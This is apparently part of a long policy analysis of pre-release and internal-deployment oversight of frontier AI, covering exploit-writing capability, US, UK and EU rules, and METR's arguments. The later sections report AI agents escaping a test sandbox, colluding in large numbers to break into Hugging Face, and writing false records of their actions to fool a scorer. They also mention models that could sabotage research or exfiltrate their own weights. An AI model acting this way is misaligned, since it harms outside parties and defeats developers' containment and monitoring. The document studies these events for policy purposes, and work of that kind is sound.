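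An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of it. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives skill at writing exploits as a main reason for the restricted release. Anthropic's earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws, but it turned the flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

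In another test, Anthropic ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. It graded the worst crash from one to five, where five means complete control of what the program does. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully updated programs.

No American law forbade a general release, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in a footnote that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the decision to withhold one either.

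### Whether scale or post-training caused the jump

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these skills. They came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which make a model better at both repairing and attacking software.

A better scaffold probably doesn't explain the gain, because Anthropic looked for flaws with the same simple set-up it had used for earlier models, in which Claude Code runs in an isolated container with a short request to find a vulnerability. The gain therefore seems to lie in the weights, but Anthropic's account doesn't make clear which stage of training produced it. The company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as before, depending on where one splits the data. After interviewing the staff involved, Anthropic attributed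 the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers, but kept the details secret. Those advances could have been in pretraining or reinforcement learning.

Anthropic had expected Mythos to be strong because of early signs during training, and it learned from testing how large the jump in hacking ability was. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks and puts the model 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Outsiders who followed that trend would have expected a model this good at writing exploits in about November.

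One possible reason for a sudden jump is that an exploit often needs several steps to work in a row. In an invented example, a model that succeeds at each of four steps 25% of the time completes the whole exploit in 0.4% of attempts. At 80% per step, it completes 41%. Fairly ordinary progress on each step would then look like a leap in working exploits, much as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued about all-or-nothing scoring in 2023. The leap would still be a concern for a hospital with a vulnerable network.

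Mythos Preview fits the capability-surprise argument of 2023 better than the revised one. The ability was already in the weights, and the developer found it in its own tests before release. The surprise was mainly its timing and size. The example does not depend on a gain made after testing, or on knowing whether pretraining or post-training produced the ability.

### The order of 2 June

The state laws modelled on California's mostly give officials documents and incident reports. They don't let officials test unreleased models. Mythos Preview made this gap harder to ignore. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* (2026) names Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as the catalyst for the administration's change of policy.

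Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of the executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), calls the final text a scaled-back version of that draft, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the two as nearly identical.

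Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the agencies 60 days to design this procedure:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on meets that standard. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
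3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. The order does not specify how long the partners have it before public release. It also bars reading Section 3 as authorising a mandatory licence, "preclearance" or permit. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* concludes that the government has no veto and that developers still decide when to release.

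The definition does not depend on training compute. M, whose pretraining used 6×10^24 operations, would be covered if it did well enough on the benchmark, and a model trained with 10^27 operations would be exempt if it was very poor at hacking. This avoids disputes over how to count reinforcement learning, distillation and synthetic data, but it leaves the government with no trigger that applies before there is a model to test. The definition also excludes models that are dangerous in other ways, such as one that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

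The procedure is poorly suited to capability gains made after release. If someone publishes a better scaffold once a model has been released, the model is no longer under development, and the order has no step for the developer to resubmit it. The order also leaves the benchmark's token budget to the agencies, and because the test is classified, outsiders cannot check whether that budget was too small.

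Secrecy has some justification, because a published benchmark can leak into training data or inform attackers. But developers may learn little about how officials assessed their models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), which also notes that the agencies have no deadline for responding and that a designation is hard to challenge. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* adds that there are no criteria for choosing the trusted partners. Being chosen may be worth a lot of money, because a software company with early access can fix its products before its competitors do.

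### The framework in practice

The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reports that Google, Microsoft and other companies had agreed in May, before the order, to give the government access to their models for national security purposes. The Department of Commerce already had voluntary testing arrangements with leading developers through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and WilmerHale describes the order as adding a classified layer to them. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with evaluation before deployment, which seems to overlook CAISI's work.

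In early August a White House official said the agencies had completed the framework on time and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes a much less voluntary process. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* asserts that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". ARI names no model, agency or legal power, so its claim is weak evidence that officials have blocked anything. The claim could still be true, because a company that depends on federal contracts and goodwill might well hold back a model when officials ask it to, and a classified benchmark would look like unspecified criteria to outsiders. If officials are preventing releases, they are using informal pressure or some other power, because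 the June order gives them no power to do so.

ARI wants Congress to replace such arrangements with binding rules. Its proposal would cover developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Government examiners would test their models and check whether their safety frameworks were adequate. Officials could stop a dangerous release immediately, but the stop would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The June order, by contrast, covers models based on their capabilities, and its duties are voluntary. ARI accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy and wants the regulator to eventually adopt a definition based on capabilities.

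### The September accord

On 29 September Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred term for AI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

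The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on dates for four of its goals. By 31 December each company must have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that missing any of these deadlines carries no penalty.

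These duties fall on companies, so they don't end when a model goes on sale. An auditor who examines M's developer in September can ask how the new scaffold has changed M, a question that doesn't arise under the June procedure. The six companies would also have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But each company hires its own auditor, and the auditors are due before the control standards they might use to judge the company.

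### The British position

A British public institute has published more about these tests than any other public institute, but no British law makes companies submit to them. On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They include a lack of statutory powers to access models, of safety evidence before release and of a power to stop dangerous models.

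In a BBC interview less than three weeks later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he objected mainly because British rules could restrict access to technology developed overseas. He also stressed that frontier development is concentrated in the United States and China. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) adds that he prefers to leave oversight to each sector's regulators.

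His argument is fairly strong against a British veto. A developer could sell its model elsewhere first, and criminals abroad could still use it against British hospitals. The argument is weaker against a duty to let AISI examine a model, which would require little of a developer beyond what it already does voluntarily. Sector regulators are also badly placed to deal with a general hacking ability, since it threatens every sector at once and none of them has authority over the attacker.

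### What a 30-day look can establish

A month is enough time to run most hacking tests, including long ones at large budgets. The NSA's testers would learn much more from a success than from a failure, as with any test run at a single budget.

The version that government reviewers receive may matter more than the number of days they have to test it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the early version of Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks but never completed "Cooling Tower", which the later version completed in 3 of 10 attempts. The later version also completed the attack on "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Ten attempts is a small sample, but a model with a 30% chance of completing "Cooling Tower" on each attempt would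 fail all ten only about 3% of the time.

Epoch AI found that some people had judged Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 because they were looking at results for its early version. Officials who have 30 days to examine an early version could make the same mistake. The order does not require the version they examine to be the one the developer releases.

Some abilities also take longer to test. An outside group gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five key insights. Anthropic treats this as a lower bound because the testers were severely short of time for experiments. Problems in a model's own behaviour may appear only after long use. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on the system card, records that a 24-hour review before wide internal use missed the most concerning behaviours.

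Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve. Mythos Preview solved so much of Anthropic's existing hacking tests that they could no longer measure its ability properly. Officials can still use such tests to establish that a model is above a threshold, which is all the designation requires, but not how far above, which would help them decide how long defenders need. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeded completely there might still be unable to break into a well-protected company.

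### What defenders gain from early access

Defenders can use an incomplete test because they can repair the real flaws it finds, even if a better scaffold might have found more. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen other findings. When security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports on various programs, they gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

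Mythos Preview's wider effect is harder to measure. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. Some of this increase may come from Anthropic's spending on a very large search rather than from the model. In curl, a heavily checked code library that several AI scanners had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in judging which ones are real and serious, which still saves time for the people who check the reports.

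Thirty days is short for this work. When Anthropic announced the model, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found, and the company allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details. The partners' access period therefore matters more to defence than the government's, and the order sets no length for it. Anthropic has kept its own restrictions for much longer than a month, and it still limits access to a later model in the series, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, to vetted security teams and life scientists.

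When one company holds back a model, defenders gain time only until a competitor releases one with similar abilities. By May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Early access can also leave slower organisations exposed for a while. Attackers can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, and Mythos Preview is good at turning known flaws into exploits, so a hospital that takes months to install updates may be in more danger after its supplier publishes a fix than before.

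## Capability gains inside companies before any release

A review in the last weeks before release can protect people only from harm that happens after the review. By the time it starts, the developer's staff may have worked with the model for months, and the developer may have trained stronger models that it doesn't plan to sell.

### METR's case for testing earlier

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay published on 17 January 2025, METR argued that tests before public release come too late for some of the largest risks. Company safety policies and much of METR's earlier work had focused on such tests. METR compares them to car crash tests and clinical trials for medical devices, which make sense because the main danger is to the customer. A powerful AI model can also harm people who never use it, even before its release.

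One danger is theft, since a thief can copy the weights as soon as they exist. Another is misuse by employees, who could use a powerful model for their own ends before the public knows it exists. The third is that the model itself, working as an agent inside the company, might sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers. METR thought this could happen even during training.

METR also considers training harder to undo than release. A company that withdraws a model from customers ends the risk that they will misuse it, but the weights remain worth stealing even if nobody runs them. The company could reduce that risk by deleting the weights or locking them away, but it has little reason to do so with a model it has just paid to train.

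At a minimum, METR wanted developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It also wanted them to forecast abilities before training, secure the weights of one model before building a more powerful one, monitor internal use, publish their policies and protect whistleblowers. It still considered testing before release probably necessary, but not sufficient. Anderljung and colleagues had made a similar point more briefly in 2023, suggesting that governments might have to license development as well as deployment.

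### How post-training widens the gap

Long reinforcement learning after pretraining produces a series of versions with new abilities, so there is no single obvious time to test a model. Suppose a developer finishes pretraining a model in January and saves a new version every few weeks. In April its engineers start using one version as a coding agent, and in June a later version writes training tasks for the model's successor. The developer tests the final version in August and releases it in September. This complies with a law that requires a test before release, but the versions used internally never had to pass a test. The successor may already be stronger than the released model.

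OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Six months of reasoning training can now make a model much more capable without a new pretraining run, so a delay of the same length can hide a larger gap between internal and public models.

Some models may never be released. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. It also reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. These are employees' opinions, so they are better evidence of the mood inside the companies than of what the models can do. Anthropic responded that keeping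 a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases.

If companies hold back the models that worry them most, a rule triggered by release will miss those models. Holding a model back would be cautious towards customers, but it would also let the developer avoid the outside scrutiny that comes with a release.

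Wiblin reports in *Landmark new METR report* that METR assessed models in internal use at four companies in 2026, and that as part of this work a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic looking for ways a hostile Claude could start an unauthorised deployment there.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Agents running on those models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a highly capable internal research model that OpenAI had not intended to release was mainly responsible. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part.

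Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

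No rule about release had yet applied to the main model, and perhaps none ever would have. The voluntary federal review set up in June would not have helped, since it starts when a developer submits a model. A stricter duty to test before release would have covered the research model only if OpenAI had decided to sell it after all.

The incident also supports the claim that post-training changes what companies' internal models can do. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet in an earlier statement quoted by Fortune (2026) the company called it "even more capable". This suggests that the difference came largely from later training, though the inference is loose because OpenAI does not say what it means by scale. The company's monitoring data are more direct evidence. Complex cheating and unauthorised communication between agents both became more common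 during a reinforcement-learning run that contributed to the research model.

Some of the trouble began during training, as METR had warned it could. OpenAI reports in its technical account that agents in training runs had reached the internet despite its restrictions by 26 May, six weeks before the attack. An internal team noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not realise its importance.

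Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Pooling their work helped much as a better scaffold would have, though no evaluator had designed the arrangement. Testing one agent alone, with any token budget, would have understated what the group could do.

The harm came from a capability test, which complicates the case for more testing. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents most involved used a very large amount of reasoning, and 93% of the tasks they discussed with one another had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Good elicitation calls for hard tasks, large reasoning budgets and few refusals, so a law that requires stronger tests will also need to require stronger containment while they run. When OpenAI later repeated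 the hacking tests using its public chatbot's instructions and software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons, which means customers had a safer system in this respect than the company's own researchers did.

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the main intrusion ended, and disclosed its role on 21 July. It was not running its monitors of the models' written reasoning during these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

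Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators spent six days at the company and looked mainly at the week from 7 to 13 July, so they did not check its account of the earlier training runs. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators took no payment and wrote that the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases they marked.

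After the incident, OpenAI locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning in all training and evaluation where the model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules apply whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model, but the company can change them at any time.

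METR then called for independent investigations of what causes such incidents. The Decoder reports that investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would fix the cause. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower inquiries could find the basic facts sooner.

### When the AI Act reaches an unreleased model

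The EU's AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name, and whether the Act covers it depends on the phrases "placing on the market" and "putting into service". According to the text in the ETO AGORA database, Article 2 covers providers who do either with AI systems, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market.

"Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the Union. If M's developer builds M into a coding agent and gives it to engineers at an office in Dublin, the agent has fairly clearly been put into service. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, sees two further ways the Act could apply, since it also covers organisations in the EU that use an AI system and foreign ones whose system produces output for use in the EU. A developer whose staff all work in California would therefore not automatically fall outside the Act.

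These routes lead to duties that cover the agent as a system. The duties to evaluate the model and reduce its systemic risks apply to the model itself, and placing a model on the market ordinarily means making it available to others. Examples in the Commission's guidelines, as BCLP summarises them, include access through an API, a public download or a chatbot. A company could argue that a model used only by its own staff has not been placed on the market. Apollo Research acknowledges this argument in its summary of Pistillo's memorandum.

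Under Recital 97, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into a system that the provider puts into service. The model's duties should not apply if the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Models with systemic risk, however, should "always" be subject to the relevant duties. The recital also excludes models used before market placement solely for research, development and prototyping.

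The Act's articles also contain two research exemptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. Pistillo reads these provisions to mean that early experiments are exempt, but later internal deployment brings a model under the Act unless its sole purpose is scientific research.

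For M, that reading and a narrower one would give these results:

| What the developer does | Pistillo's reading | Narrower reading |
|---|---|---|
| Trains and tests M before any internal deployment | Exempt | Exempt |
| Gives staff in the EU an agent built on M for ordinary work | Agent and model covered | Agent covered, model perhaps not |
| Builds M solely for scientific research and uses it only for that | Exempt | Exempt |
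| Sells access to M in the EU | Covered, including duties during development | Covered, including duties during development |

The last row matters because companies sometimes describe the Act's duties as if they began at release. For a covered model with systemic risk, the provider has to assess and reduce the risk throughout the model's life, including before it reaches the market. But under the narrower reading, those earlier duties don't apply to M if it never reaches the market. A developer could then reduce its legal duties by never putting its most dangerous model on the market.

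Andrš (2026) takes the broader view that companies cannot assume an in-house model falls outside the Act. The article, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, appeared in the legal publication Lawfare on 16 September, three weeks after OpenAI's report. Andrš thinks the question of in-house coverage is especially important if AI systems begin to build their successors, since much of that work would happen through internal deployment.

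This view fits the purpose of the systemic-risk rules and the word "always" in the recital, but the narrower reading fits the wording of Article 2 better. A recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. The law is unsettled, as Pistillo also says.

Even the broader view may not cover the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was running a test. The exclusion for real-world testing reads more naturally as covering planned trials than an accident. The Commission might have an easier route through GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had placed that model on the EU market, it would still have a duty to manage the model's risks during later internal tests.

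### The Commission's response

Anthropic had a similar incident that summer, when one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began two days later.

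In September the Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including the testing at the two companies, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said this did not give companies enough legal certainty. He wanted the Commission to explain how it read the research exemption, and thought the Act would need updating if the exemption proved broad. He thought the risk appears when the technology becomes available, not when a company offers it to the public.

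*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the Commission's AI Office then found the documents both companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies but said that the office's first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of use. One question was whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of. Testing the finished model would not answer this, because the question is about how the company works.

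On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). An investigation would be the first serious test of how far the Act applies before release.

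The remedies are also less suited to such cases, because keeping a model off the European market does not penalize a company that does not plan to sell it. The Commission could still evaluate the model, request safeguards or impose a fine, but only if the Act applies.

### Internal use under the state laws

California's SB 53 avoids part of this dispute by explicitly covering internal use. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The framework must also describe how they review those risks before deciding to use a model extensively within the company. They must send the state a summary of any such risk assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

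These provisions reflect METR's argument more than most of the law does, but they let the company decide what counts as an adequate assessment. The word "any" weakens the reporting duty, since a company that has made no new assessment may have little to summarise. A company never has to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps permanently internal, because that duty starts at deployment. Outsiders cannot tell whether SB 53 covered OpenAI's research model, because they do not know whether it took more than 10^26 operations.

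It is also unclear whether the Hugging Face attack was a "critical safety incident" that OpenAI had to report. With no sign of deaths or injuries, the answer depends on whether the agents deceived their developer. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained false records of the agents' actions, all on a small scale. The agents' written reasoning was about fooling an automated scorer, not people. The state could argue that the scorer belonged to OpenAI and that the company designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. It would still have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The answer matters little in practice here because OpenAI told the public within two days of detecting the activity, but another company might not disclose a similar incident.

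The similar laws in New York and Illinois don't require a model to pass a government test before staff may use it either. They differ more in how the state might learn of a problem. New York's registration duty can begin before any release, because it covers developing a frontier model as well as deploying one. But the state's lack of whistleblower protection matters more for internal models than for public ones, because employees may be the only people who know about them. Illinois's yearly audit could check whether a company followed its own rules on internal use.

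Singer, Ziosi and colleagues warn that California will also have to respond to AI that fully automates AI research. A state that learns about models mainly when they are released would struggle to see that happening.

California also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot", but that does not settle whether the company should have foreseen it. A lawsuit can come only after something has gone wrong, but if the state wins, developers will have a stronger financial reason to contain unreleased models, even where no law sets a test for them.

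### Objections to duties before release

Researchers need to run a model, including versions with few safeguards, to learn what it can do. A law that forbade running a model until tests had shown it to be safe would also forbid those tests. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act, even with its exemptions, often fails to account for how AI research is done, and explores changes and interpretations that would ease the problem. A university group that studies small models could face legal costs out of proportion to any danger.

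This objection is strong against a general requirement for approval before research, but weaker against containment duties for the few companies with the most capable models. METR itself compares them to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which must take strict precautions long before anyone has a product to sell. Such rules restrict how researchers work without requiring them to know the results in advance.

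It is also difficult to say when a duty that applies before release should begin. A release has a date, but "widespread internal use" could mean fifty engineers or five thousand. A developer may save hundreds of versions of a model, and testing every one thoroughly would be wasteful. OpenAI's capability trigger avoids counting users, but someone has to measure a version's ability to know whether the trigger applies. A regulator could instead require a light test after a set amount of reinforcement learning, and a fuller one before the developer gives the model new tools or access to important systems. These thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, but easier to check than a general duty to notice when a model has become dangerous.

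Disclosure can also create security risks. Thieves could learn which weights to steal from a public report that an unreleased model is unusually good at hacking, and a detailed account of the model's weaknesses could help an attacker. METR accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security, and that secrecy about a model's existence gives it some protection. It therefore asks companies to publish how they make decisions and to disclose dangerous abilities responsibly, though not necessarily immediately. SB 53 keeps the summaries of internal risk out of public records for similar reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot judge how good those summaries are, so it matters whether the state has staff who can.

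Precautions slow research down. OpenAI says its pause and new controls brought significant costs and delays. A company that accepts these alone may lose ground to a less careful competitor, which is an argument for applying the same minimum rules to all leading developers. It is a weaker argument for having no rules, because OpenAI's test also burdened Hugging Face, which had not agreed to it.
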